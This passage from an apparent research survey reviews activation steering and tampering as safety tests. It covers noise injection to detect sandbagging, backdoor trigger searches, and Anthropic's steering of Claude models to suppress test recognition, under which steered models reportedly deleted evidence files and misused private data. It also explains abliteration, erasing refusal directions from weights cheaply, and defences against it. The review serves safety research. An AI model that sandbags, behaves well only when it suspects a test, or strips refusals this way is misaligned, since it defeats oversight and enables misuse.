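Tampering restored between about 3 and 36 times as many percentage points as prompts did. Ranking the models by their tampering results also puts some of them in the wrong order. Prompts restored 8 points in the RMU model and 1 in the RepNoise model, but tampering restored 31 and 36, respectively. An upper limit is useful only if it is reasonably close to what prompts can do. Assuming that every attack restores everything a model had lost would also give a cautious estimate for nearly every model, without any tests.

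In six of the eight unlearned models, one training step on 64 passages of harmless biology raised the score by more than 25 points. As in Sheshadri and colleagues' retraining tests, this quick recovery suggests that the knowledge is still in the model, but a prompt may not be able to bring it out.

Of the eight methods, only TAR mostly withstood fine-tuning, and its models often struggled to write fluently. This is a problem for Casper's further proposal that developers could argue a closed model is safe because it resists brief fine-tuning. The argument requires a model that resists fine-tuning and remains useful, and none of the methods produced one.

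### Models that refuse harmful requests

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine versions of Llama-3-8B, using attacks that tried to make them comply with harmful requests. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of the five prompt attacks, although nine models are too few to rule one out. The success of tampering did correlate with that of Cascade, a private multi-turn attack. But Cascade was often at least as successful as fine-tuning, so the success of fine-tuning wasn't an upper limit on Cascade's.

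Mishra and colleagues give a more direct counterexample. They compared steering that removes the refusal direction with one text attack, which forces the model to begin its answer with the word "Here". The table shows the percentage of 572 harmful requests that each model complied with.

| Model | No attack | "Here" attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 49.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
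| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7 | 77.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |

The six ordinary models failed under both steering and the text attack. The model with latent adversarial training complied 91% of the time under steering but never under the text attack, so for this model, failure under steering did not predict failure under this text attack.

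The scores are rough because Mishra and colleagues counted successes by looking for set phrases in the answers. An answer might count as compliance without containing any real help, which may partly explain why Qwen appears to comply with more than half of the requests without an attack.

The comparison also involves only one text attack, and a model that resists it could still fail on other prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues jailbroke their own Llama-3 model by hand after latent adversarial training. Che and colleagues included that model among the nine they attacked, and found Cascade and fine-tuning especially effective against the group. The 91% might therefore have been a reasonable warning about prompts that Mishra and colleagues didn't try.

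Steering succeeded at least 91% of the time on all seven models, so it couldn't distinguish models that resist the text attack from models that don't. Weaker steering might have separated them. Testers could gradually increase the steering strength, record the point at which each model begins to comply, and check whether that point predicts the model's resistance to the text attack.

### Knowledge that a model conceals

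As early as 2024, *Soft Prompt Threats* used these attacks to extract information from a model rather than break it. It tested a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On 55 questions about the books, the original model got 34.5% right and the altered one got 3.6%. Attacking the altered model with a single made-up embedding raised its score to 30.9%. The attack only pushed the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase that didn't contain the answer, so the answers probably came from the model.

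The study also included a test without any attack, in which the model answered each question 100 times and chose its words more randomly. The right answer came up at least once for 27.8% of the questions. In this case, then, a persistent user asking ordinary questions could have found most of what the embedding attack recovered.

The comparison with the original model is less fair because the original had one attempt at each question, while the attacked model got credit if the right answer appeared in any of several attempts. More attempts make a lucky guess more likely. Testing a model that was not trained on the books would have shown how many of these answers came from guessing. The study did test the attack on new questions, and an embedding optimised on a quarter of the questions recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest.

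Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, look for concealed abilities without optimising anything. They study "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They add random noise to the model's weights, not its activations, and increase the noise in small steps. Random noise shouldn't give a model new abilities, so if the score rises considerably, the noise has probably disrupted whatever was holding it down. They measure

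improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

and take the best result from five trials.

The tests covered models instructed to do badly and models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Mistral Large was also given a maths test and allowed to find a note saying that a model that did too well wouldn't be released, which made it underperform without being told to. Across all the tests, the ratios were 1.18 to 10.29 for underperforming models and 1.00 to 1.14 for models doing their best. A simple classifier that used only the ratio identified underperforming models with 96.2% accuracy, including on models it hadn't seen.

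The results for models doing their best are an essential comparison, because taking the highest of several hundred noisy scores will usually produce a small improvement by luck. Without them, a ratio of 1.14 might look like evidence of sandbagging. The gap between trying and underperforming can be quite small. Llama-3-8B had a ratio of 1.14 when it was trying on one test and 1.18 when it was underperforming on another.

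In these experiments, the researchers knew that a prompt could bring out the ability, because they had the password or could change the instructions. This supports using noise to detect abilities a model already has. The result is harder to apply to harmful behaviour, because a model doesn't need a hidden ability to stop refusing. Korznikov and colleagues got models to stop refusing up to 13% of the time with random vectors, and some of those failures may have come from the disturbance alone.

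### From a direction to a new input

The most useful prediction would lead the tester to an input that causes the failure, rather than only indicate a general level of risk. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, attempt this with image classifiers. They plant a backdoor for one label, then take the difference between the average activations for images with the trigger and for the same images without it. Moving the activations of clean images in that direction raised the probability of the planted label from about 7% to nearly 100%.

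They next search for new images that move the activations in this direction. Starting with a clean image x, the search changes its pixels slightly to maximise

−L(x) + β · (activations of x · d)

where L is the loss on the planted label, d is the direction and β controls how much the direction counts. The search found changes that produced the planted label in 63% to 100% of cases, depending on the classifier, the images and the type of backdoor. It also worked after training had apparently removed the backdoor. One defence reduced the original trigger's success to between 7% and 10%, about what chance would give, but the guided search still succeeded 63% to 85% of the time.

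A direction in activation space did lead to new working inputs, but the tester had to know the trigger to calculate the direction, and it isn't clear that the direction helped. Abad and colleagues also ran an ordinary attack that changed the pixels to produce the planted label without using the direction. On the one network for which they report both attacks, with the same limit on pixel changes, the ordinary attack did as well or better in all twelve comparisons. On the largest images with one kind of trigger, it succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the search guided by the direction.

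Abad and colleagues see the direction mainly as a way to confirm that an attack uses the backdoor. This is hard to confirm with the direction, because moving activations along it mostly raises the score of the planted label. Almost any change that makes the classifier choose that label would probably move the activations somewhat along the direction, whether or not the change uses the backdoor.

An obvious check is to run the same search on a classifier that never had a backdoor. Abad and colleagues confirmed that the original triggers have no effect on clean classifiers, but that doesn't show how often the search would succeed on them. Small pixel changes can easily push ordinary image classifiers towards a chosen label. If the search works nearly as often on a clean classifier, its success after a defence is weak evidence that the backdoor survived.

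### False positives and the controls that reveal them

As an invented example, suppose a tester checks 200 forbidden behaviours in one model, and prompts can cause only 20 of them.

| | Some prompt causes it | No prompt causes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edit causes it | 18 | 90 | 108 |
| No edit causes it | 2 | 90 | 92 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The edits bring out 18 of the 20 behaviours that a prompt can cause, but they also produce 90 false positives, so only 17% of the 108 behaviours they bring out are real problems. They are much better at showing that a prompt is unlikely to cause a behaviour. When the edits fail to bring one out, the chance that a prompt can cause it falls from 10% to about 2%.

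If the edits were strong enough to bring out all 200 behaviours, they would catch every real problem but provide no information, because 10% of the behaviours brought out would be real problems, the same share as before the test. The steering in Mishra and colleagues' experiment comes close to this.

Nobody can fill in such a table with certainty for a real model, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt triggers the failure. The count of false positives therefore depends on how thoroughly the testers searched.

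A convincing study would need to compare the optimised edits with random vectors of the same length, to check that optimisation improves the prediction. Che and colleagues' eleven attacks don't include random edits like these, although the success of their weight-deletion test suggests that undirected damage can be a good predictor of failures found with prompts.

The study would also need to run the same attack on a clean model. For a backdoor, this is a model trained the same way but without the trigger, and for unlearning, it is a model that never learned the material. If an edit produces the bad behaviour in 80% of tests on the backdoored model and 75% on the clean one, the backdoor can account for very little of the 80%.

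Finally, testers should measure the prediction on jailbreaks that played no part in choosing the attack, preferably ones that a separate team has kept secret. If they try many layers, budgets and vectors and keep the combination that best matches ten known jailbreaks, it will match those ten partly because it was selected to. The UK institute's private attack came closest to such a test, and the activation attacks predicted it poorly.

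## What have developers learned by steering their own models before release?

Developers often test a model's safety with invented scenarios, such as a company whose emails give the model a chance to commit blackmail or destroy evidence. The results can mislead if the model recognises the scenario as a test, because it may behave better than it would if it took the emails to be real. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that this partly explained the model's low rates of deception, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic chose not to publish full results from one set of scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, according to a passage the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

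A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding the runs in which it mentions one doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic therefore looks for directions in the activations that are linked to this recognition, subtracts them during safety tests, and checks whether the model behaves worse. This method chooses directions for their apparent meaning, rather than optimising them to cause harm as the attacks in earlier sections do.

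### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the model's safety report, contains the first published case. Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared how active its features were in an early version of the model and in the final one. On tests for misbehaviour, several features related to fake or fictional content were much more active in the final version. In one set of scenarios, the researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested couldn't have caused the increase there.

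The researchers assembled 14 directions. Four were features from this comparison, including "fake or suspicious content", and six were other features that seemed relevant, such as "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the last four was the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts. In one pair, one prompt described the model as undergoing testing and the other described it as having a conversation. They then subtracted one direction at a time at every token position.

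Their main test used 100 invented scenarios that closely resembled ones from the model's training. Without steering, the model remarked on being tested in more than 80% of them and took no misaligned action in any. Subtracting any of the directions made these remarks much less common. Most directions led to misaligned actions in 0% to 5% of the scenarios, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Ten random features from the autoencoder produced no misaligned actions, although they also made the remarks somewhat less common. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any steering.

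Mishra and colleagues repeat an 8% figure for steering "Claude 4.5", but they cite the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The figure matches the Sonnet 4.5 card, where it is the highest result from 14 directions on one set of scenarios, so it overstates the typical effect. Luck alone probably doesn't explain it, because if every direction had a true rate of 1%, the chance of any reaching 8 in 100 would be less than one in a thousand.

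The effect was smaller on other tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the model always mentioned being tested and never misbehaved. Steering made it misbehave in one or a few cases, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% without steering. In scenarios about financial crime, the model mentioned being tested only 10% of the time, and steering never made it misbehave.

The researchers also steered the model during longer conversations in which another AI system set up the situation and looked for bad behaviour. Steering with several directions increased this behaviour, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. When the researchers suppressed one direction, the model trained a content filter on private user data marked "do not use", while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Most of the increase came from the model going along with harmful instructions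 or leading scenarios, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same edits, and steering it along some directions made it misbehave more often than Sonnet 4 on the main test. Anthropic concluded that part of the improvement during training probably came from the model recognising tests, and that the rest was independent of it.

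### Revealed or damaged

If a model behaves badly after steering, the edit may have revealed what the model would do if it took the situation as real, or it may have damaged whatever normally makes the model behave well. Similarly, if someone takes a drug that makes them forget about a shop's cameras and then steals something, it may be that only the cameras had kept them honest, or the drug may have weakened their self-control.

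The random features are evidence against the simplest kind of damage, in which any edit of that length would cause misbehaviour. But their length matched only that of the autoencoder directions. Anthropic scaled the four directions from contrasting prompts separately and didn't make their lengths equal, so the random features are a weaker comparison for those.

In one example that Anthropic describes in detail, the model had the chance to delete files that showed its own misconduct. Without steering, it refused at length. When Anthropic suppressed the direction for testing, one of those four, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic notes that when the model misbehaves in such scenarios without steering, it usually reasons about the decision first. One explanation it offers is that the edit had somewhat damaged the model's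 reasoning.

Steering could also damage ethical behaviour specifically, since Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might combine it with recognition of tests. Suppose one activation represents that a scenario is a test, a second makes the model consider ethics, and both start at 1. Subtracting a direction that contains only test recognition, (1, 0), gives (0, 1), so the model treats the scenario as real and still considers ethics. Subtracting a mixed direction, (0.7, 0.7), gives (0.3, 0.3), so the model mentions tests less and misbehaves more. That result doesn't show how the model would behave in a real situation, where the second activation would still be at 1.

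Comparing with random directions wouldn't expose this problem, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction would barely change either activation. It would appear harmless whether or not the chosen direction was a mixture. Anthropic thinks a mixture is less likely because its contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. This is reasonable, but a model may have learned to associate being tested with being careful, so the word "testing" could activate both.

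Anthropic's researchers also looked for a connection between recognition and behaviour without editing the model. They ran the earlier version of the model ten times on each of the 100 scenarios. Among the runs in which it didn't mention a test, the activity of four features linked to recognition predicted whether it behaved well only slightly better than chance. Damage from editing can't explain this result, but differences between the scenarios might, because a clumsily written one could both look fake and be less tempting.

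### Later models

Anthropic repeated the experiments on later models with different directions and tests. The table compares the edits with their controls. The results for every model except Sonnet 4.5 come from automated audits, in which another AI system runs long conversations with the model.

| Model | Length of the edit | Control edits | Effect of suppressing test recognition | Effect of the controls |
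|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Adjusted by hand | Random features | Misaligned actions rose from 0% to at most 8–9% | No misaligned actions |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.25 of the average activation, one layer | Random features | Modest rise | Similar but weaker |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.1 of the average activation, all layers | Differences between neutral sentences | Moderate rise from one direction of four | Much smaller |
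| Mythos Preview (early version) | 0.1 of the average activation, all layers | Differences between neutral sentences | Moderate rise from all three directions | Smaller or not significant |

Anthropic removed scenarios that resembled its tests from Opus 4.5's training, hoping that recognising a test would affect the model less. The UK AI Security Institute found that, when neither model reasoned before answering, an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 12.7% of scenarios, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. But when asked directly, the early version was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real use, so a model can mention tests less without becoming worse at recognising them. By the end of training, Opus 4.5 mentioned testing about as often as Sonnet 4.5.

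The random features used as controls had more effect on Opus 4.5 than on Sonnet 4.5. In the audits, they increased misbehaviour, though by less than the chosen directions did, and Anthropic concluded that some of the increase came simply from pushing the model into unusual states. On tests of deception and flattery, some chosen directions made the model behave worse and others better, and random features sometimes changed the scores by a similar amount. A general disturbance to the model could produce this pattern. The model rarely mentioned being tested in these scenarios, so there may have been little recognition to suppress. The blackmail test gave a clearer result, because misbehaviour rose slightly under some chosen directions but not under random ones.

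For Opus 4.6, Anthropic made its control directions from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. These controls more closely match steering directions that also come from contrasting prompts. Only the direction contrasting testing with conversation had a clear effect, mainly making the model cooperate more with misuse and with harmful operator instructions. Steered this way, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than unsteered Opus 4.5 but less than Sonnet 4.5.

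Anthropic also tested both Opus models, while steered, on practical biology questions. Steering didn't significantly change their scores, which gives no sign that the models had been hiding knowledge. This also suggests that steering didn't cause broad damage, but a model could still answer biology questions correctly after losing some of its inclination to refuse to take part in a crime.

Opus 4.6 almost never committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed anyone for a crime, with or without steering. This is reassuring only if the steering made the model stop recognising the tests. To check, Anthropic used an activation oracle on the blackmail scenarios. Steering nearly eliminated the model's remarks about being tested. It also substantially reduced the unspoken signs of recognition that the oracle found, but these remained fairly common.

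The remaining signs are hard to interpret, because Anthropic counted a run as showing recognition if the oracle's description of any one of 50 sampled tokens suggested it. If these descriptions wrongly suggested recognition for 2% of tokens, independently, Anthropic would count 64% of runs without recognition as showing it. The reduction is therefore more informative than the level that remained.

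For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that steering along each of the three directions increased misbehaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse. The steered model still behaved better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Its average deception score also rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. Anthropic made one of the three directions from prompts about agents that behave differently when nobody is watching. Since these prompts describe conduct as well as testing, that direction seems more likely than the others to mix the two.

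Anthropic also measured how often Mythos Preview recognises a test without steering. In the audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some sign of recognition, usually unspoken. In ordinary coding work inside the company, the figure was about 0.3%. This supports the idea that suppressing recognition brings a model closer to how it operates in real use, although Anthropic warns that the model could falsely suspect a test more often in high-stakes work. Safety scores in the scenarios with the most unspoken recognition weren't noticeably different from those in the others, which suggests that recognition did little to improve the model's behaviour.

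Anthropic found that steering with the same three directions affected deception and important omissions slightly more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, but the effect was still modest. Claude Sonnet 5 mentions significantly more often than its predecessors that it is being tested, and its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic reports only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far and considers the trend worth watching. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but recommended investigating the model's recognition of tests more deeply.

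### When suspicion is useful

Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 offers another explanation for the increase in misuse, which is that the model may recognise people with bad intentions partly by wondering whether a situation is a test. If a user invented an elaborate story to get help with a crime, the model might notice that the story seems contrived, suspect a test and refuse. It would refuse a real criminal for the same reason.

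Suppressing the suspicion would then remove a protection the model also has in real use, so the steered results would overstate the risk. This explanation fits the results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview fairly well, since cooperation with misuse increased more than other kinds of bad behaviour. Developers could test it by checking whether the direction that represents being tested is also active when real users attempt misuse. If it is, they shouldn't assume the deployed model would behave like the steered one.

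### Models whose deployed behaviour is known

Nobody knows how often Claude would misbehave if it took these scenarios as real, so Anthropic can't check whether steering gives the right answer. Hua and colleagues (2025) could check in *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed*, because they trained a model to behave differently when tested. It learned to write type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often during tests than in use. It also learned that a particular cue in the prompt always meant a test. Steering made it act as though it was in use even when the cue was present. The researchers made the steering vector from the model before this training, so the vector couldn't have picked up the new habit directly.

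The experiment shows that suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested can uncover a difference between its tested and deployed behaviour. It is less informative about whether steering damaged the model, because the correct behaviour was to stop adding type hints, and an edit that made the model careless might have the same effect. Asking the steered model for type hints could help distinguish the two by showing whether it can still follow the instruction.

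The experiment also can't show whether a direction combines recognition of tests with ethics. Type hints have nothing to do with ethics, so steering with a mixed direction could still remove them and get a perfect score. A better test would use two models that behave well whenever they recognise a test, one trained to misbehave in real use and the other trained to behave well there too. If steering raised misbehaviour from 0% to 30% in the first model and from 0% to 5% in the second, the 5% would be an estimate of how much misbehaviour came from weakening the model's ethics rather than its recognition of tests.

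Anthropic used Hua and colleagues' prompts to make some of its directions for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In Opus 4.6, these directions had much less effect than the one made by contrasting testing with conversation. Prompts that work on a model trained to react to tests may therefore not find the most important direction in another model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reconstructs Hua and colleagues' method in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Outside researchers can repeat experiments on these models but not on Claude.

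Developers could also make the test more convincing instead of steering the model. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0% of the original scenarios and in 8% when steered. The developers then add realistic emails and files to the scenarios, keeping the temptation the same, until the unsteered model shows as little sign of recognising a test as the steered model did. If it now misbehaves about 8% of the time, the steering probably revealed what the model would do when it doesn't recognise a test. If it still never misbehaves, the steering probably caused the misbehaviour.

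## How practical is activation editing as an attack on open-weight models?

Someone who has downloaded a model can compute f(x), add δ and pass the result to g, so they don't need a prompt that produces the edited state. People who run a chatbot can reasonably discount an activation attack that no prompt reproduces, but the theorems about unreachable states don't protect the developer of an open-weight model. The edited state can also be unnatural, as long as the answer is useful to the attacker.

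### Erasing a direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a very simple edit that stops chat models from refusing. They studied 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations on harmful requests and subtracted the average on harmless ones:

r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

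If r̂ is r scaled to length one, the edit removes whatever part of each activation vector h lies along it:

h′ = h − r̂(r̂ · h)

The two-activation model from earlier sections refuses when 3 times the first activation plus 4 times the second is above 5. Suppose its activations average (2, 1) on harmful requests and (1.1, −0.2) on harmless ones. The difference is (0.9, 1.2), which scaled to length 1 gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful state has a component of 2 along r̂, and removing it leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. Every other state also scores 0 after the edit, because the score depends only on the component along r̂, so the model can no longer refuse anything.

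The 13 real models came close to this idealized example. They refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before the edit and far fewer after it. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, one model replied that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

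On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen models complied 78% to 84% of the time. The edited Llama-2 models complied only 4% to 23% of the time with their default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and 61% to 80% of the time without it. The higher Llama-2 figures are the relevant ones for this attack, since anyone running their own copy can leave the system prompt out.

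### Making the edit permanent

The attacker doesn't have to intervene while the model runs. Because the residual stream is a sum, erasing a direction from it is the same as erasing that direction from each term. If the embedding contributes (1.5, 0.5) to the harmful state and a layer contributes (0.5, 0.5), erasing r̂ from each gives (0.72, −0.54) and (0.08, −0.06), which add up to (0.8, −0.6), as before.

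A matrix W that writes to the residual stream can therefore have the direction removed in advance:

W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)

Once every such matrix is changed this way, no part of the model can write along r̂. The result is an ordinary model file, and people who download it can use it without knowing anything about activations.

Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of the edit at under $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. After the edit, all but two of the 13 models scored within the margin of error of their original results on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because its questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes come close to subjects that the models would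 normally refuse to discuss.

The edit can do more damage in some models because their activations may not normally have a zero component along r̂. In the two-activation example, harmless requests have an average component of 0.5 along r̂, so setting it to zero changes their activations too. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that a model with a different architecture, RWKV, produced nonsense after the direction was removed.

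### Several directions and newer models

Later work has revised the claim that refusal has only one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a cone of many directions that affect refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, from safety refusals to cases where the model lacks an ability or needs more information, and found that their directions differed. But steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

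An attacker who erases only one direction may still get some refusals. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), erasing one direction from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 1% to 65%. Erasing five directions, chosen by a more elaborate method, raised it to 96%.

The same experiments included random directions as a control. Erasing up to ten of them did not change refusal rates at all in the Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but it made the smallest Qwen3 model more compliant. The effect on the larger models therefore depended on which directions were erased.

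*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that refusal has not become uniformly harder to remove in recent Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral models than in their predecessors. "Abliteration" is the popular name for erasing refusal directions. There is less evidence on reasoning models. A model that writes out its reasoning has more chances to reconsider a harmful request, but a permanent edit also affects every token of that reasoning. Several of these studies include Qwen3 models, which can reason before answering, but the studies' main results don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

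### Steering that nobody meant to be harmful

Refusal can also weaken when someone steers a model for an innocent reason. Korznikov and colleagues reported that steering with random vectors produced compliance rates of 1% to 13%, revised from 2% to 27% in the first version of their paper. The first version also found that directions with harmless labels raised compliance by 2 to 4 percentage points more than random ones. The later version calls the two "comparable", so the evidence no longer shows that harmlessly labelled directions weaken refusal more.

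These results are consistent with the control in which erasing random directions did nothing, because the edits differ greatly in size. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, erasing one random direction typically removes a component about 1/64 as long as the original vector. Korznikov and colleagues added vectors up to twice as long as the average activation.

Other studies have found larger effects. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%. Combining the steering with simple prompt attacks raised it to 80%. *Steering Externalities* reports that vectors made from benign data also increase the risk of jailbreaks.

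This side effect may be avoidable. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* attributes it to a component of the vector that disrupts the model's safety mechanisms but contributes little to the intended effect. Its method removes that component while preserving that effect and limiting false refusals.

### Editing compared with prompting and fine-tuning

An attacker who has the weights can edit the model's activations, use ordinary jailbreaks, or retrain the model. These methods differ in their requirements and results.

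| | Jailbreak prompt | Erasing refusal | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Text input | Weights | Weights, or a service that trains hosted models |
| Data | Often one request at a time | Harmful and harmless requests, without answers | Example answers or technical text |
| Compute | From nothing to a long automated search | Under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model | From a few examples to many hours on specialised processors |
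| Persistence | One conversation, until the provider blocks it | Every copy of the altered file | Every copy of the altered file |
| Side effects | Can make answers worse | Usually small | Depend on the training data |
| New knowledge | Only what the prompt supplies | None | Possible, given suitable data |

Prompts and activation edits may work through the same part of a model. Arditi and colleagues found a string of tokens that stopped a small Qwen model from refusing and reduced its activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests. Random strings of the same length did not have this effect. They tested only one string on one model, but the result plausibly shows how a prompt could approximate the edit without reproducing the edited state.

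The last row of the table matters most for judging the danger. Erasing a direction can make a model answer questions it would have refused, but it doesn't add knowledge. A model that never learned how to carry out a difficult laboratory procedure may give a confident but useless answer once its refusal is gone.

Much harmful behaviour, though, requires little knowledge or only knowledge the model already has. A model that can write a business email can also write a fraudulent one. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers often fine-tune a model to remove its refusals rather than to teach it anything. Erasing a direction also removes refusals and takes less compute.

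### Altered models in circulation

People already use this attack outside research labs. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), people uploaded 3,471 original models with deliberately weakened safety training to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between January 2024 and early March 2026. The count includes fine-tuned models as well as edited ones. Other users repackaged these as 8,164 compressed versions, many of which can run on a home computer.

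Publication rose from about 89 new originals a month to about 338 when an automated tool for erasing refusal appeared in late 2025. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026, so activation-based edits had by then overtaken all other methods combined, including fine-tuning.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. These figures show why deleting a model from its original page achieves little, since other accounts and sites will often have copies. They don't measure how many people use the models or how much harm results, and a language model did the sorting on Hugging Face.

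### Making refusal harder to erase

One defence is to make refusals depend on more than a single signal. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to give longer refusals that explain their reasons. Erasing the refusal direction then lowered these models' refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary models.

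*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) tests a defense that disguises the refusal signal with random substitutes and adjusts the parts of the model that read it. After an attack, the defended Llama-3-8B scored only 2.16 points higher on refusal than the undefended version. Gemma-2-9B gained 14.70 points but lost more of its usefulness.

Tamper-resistant training was designed to defend against harmful fine-tuning rather than activation editing. TAR, one of the methods that Che and colleagues tested, simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to keep refusing afterwards. A related method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. Kuo and colleagues tested both on Llama-3.1-8B by erasing refusal directions. On one set of harmful requests, this raised the attack success rate from 2% to 73% with SEAM, from 5% to 26%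 with TAR, and from 13% to 85% with no defense.

Those numbers overstate what one altered model would do, because a request counted as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on it. With a single version chosen in advance, the success rate for SEAM fell from 73% to 58%. The results for TAR are uncertain because, on another set of requests, the main comparison gives a success rate of 33%, but a breakdown by number of attempts gives 77% for what appears to be the same test.

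Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to deprive the attacker of the direction itself. Their training reduces the separation between harmful and harmless requests along r̂, which they measure as

separation = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

In the two-activation example, the averages along r̂ are 2 and 0.5. If each group has a variance of 0.25, the separation is 1.5² / 0.5 = 4.5. If training moves the averages to 1.3 and 1.2 without changing the variances, the separation falls to 0.02, and the difference between the averages no longer reveals much about refusal. The training also rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so refusal has to depend on something harder to erase.

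They compared this method with six others on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. ART, Kuo and colleagues' proposed defence, trains a model while its refusal direction is missing. AMRA is Truong's method, and LAT is the latent adversarial training described earlier. Harm runs from 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of responses that address the question, which exposes models that seem safe only because they no longer work properly.

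| Defence | Harm after erasing one direction | Harm after an automated search for the best edit | Responses that address the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 99% |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 99.5% |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 97% |
| LAT | 0.61 | 0.86 | 83% |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 53% |

AMRA has the lowest harm scores, but nearly half of its responses don't address the question. LAT reduced harm from attacks that start the model's answer for it, but the best edit worked as well on the LAT-trained model as on the undefended one. This agrees with the earlier result that a LAT-trained Llama resisted a text attack but failed under steering. LAT trains a model to withstand edits of limited size, and erasing a direction everywhere is a different kind of change.

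INSEP did best overall, but its developers ran the comparison and left out two important attacks: fine-tuning the defended models to remove refusal, and optimising a new direction against the finished defence. The attackers' sample requests also largely overlapped with the ones used to train INSEP, although the defence held up when they didn't overlap. Brugere and colleagues claim only to have increased the resources this family of attacks requires.

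### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer who expects attackers to remove a model's refusals can try to limit the dangerous knowledge the model has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

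They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects.

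Activation attacks raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the edits led the models to use general tricks for multiple-choice tests. One such trick, always choosing the longest answer, scores 46% on the original version of the test, against 25% for guessing. An activation attack can therefore appear to recover knowledge that a model never had.

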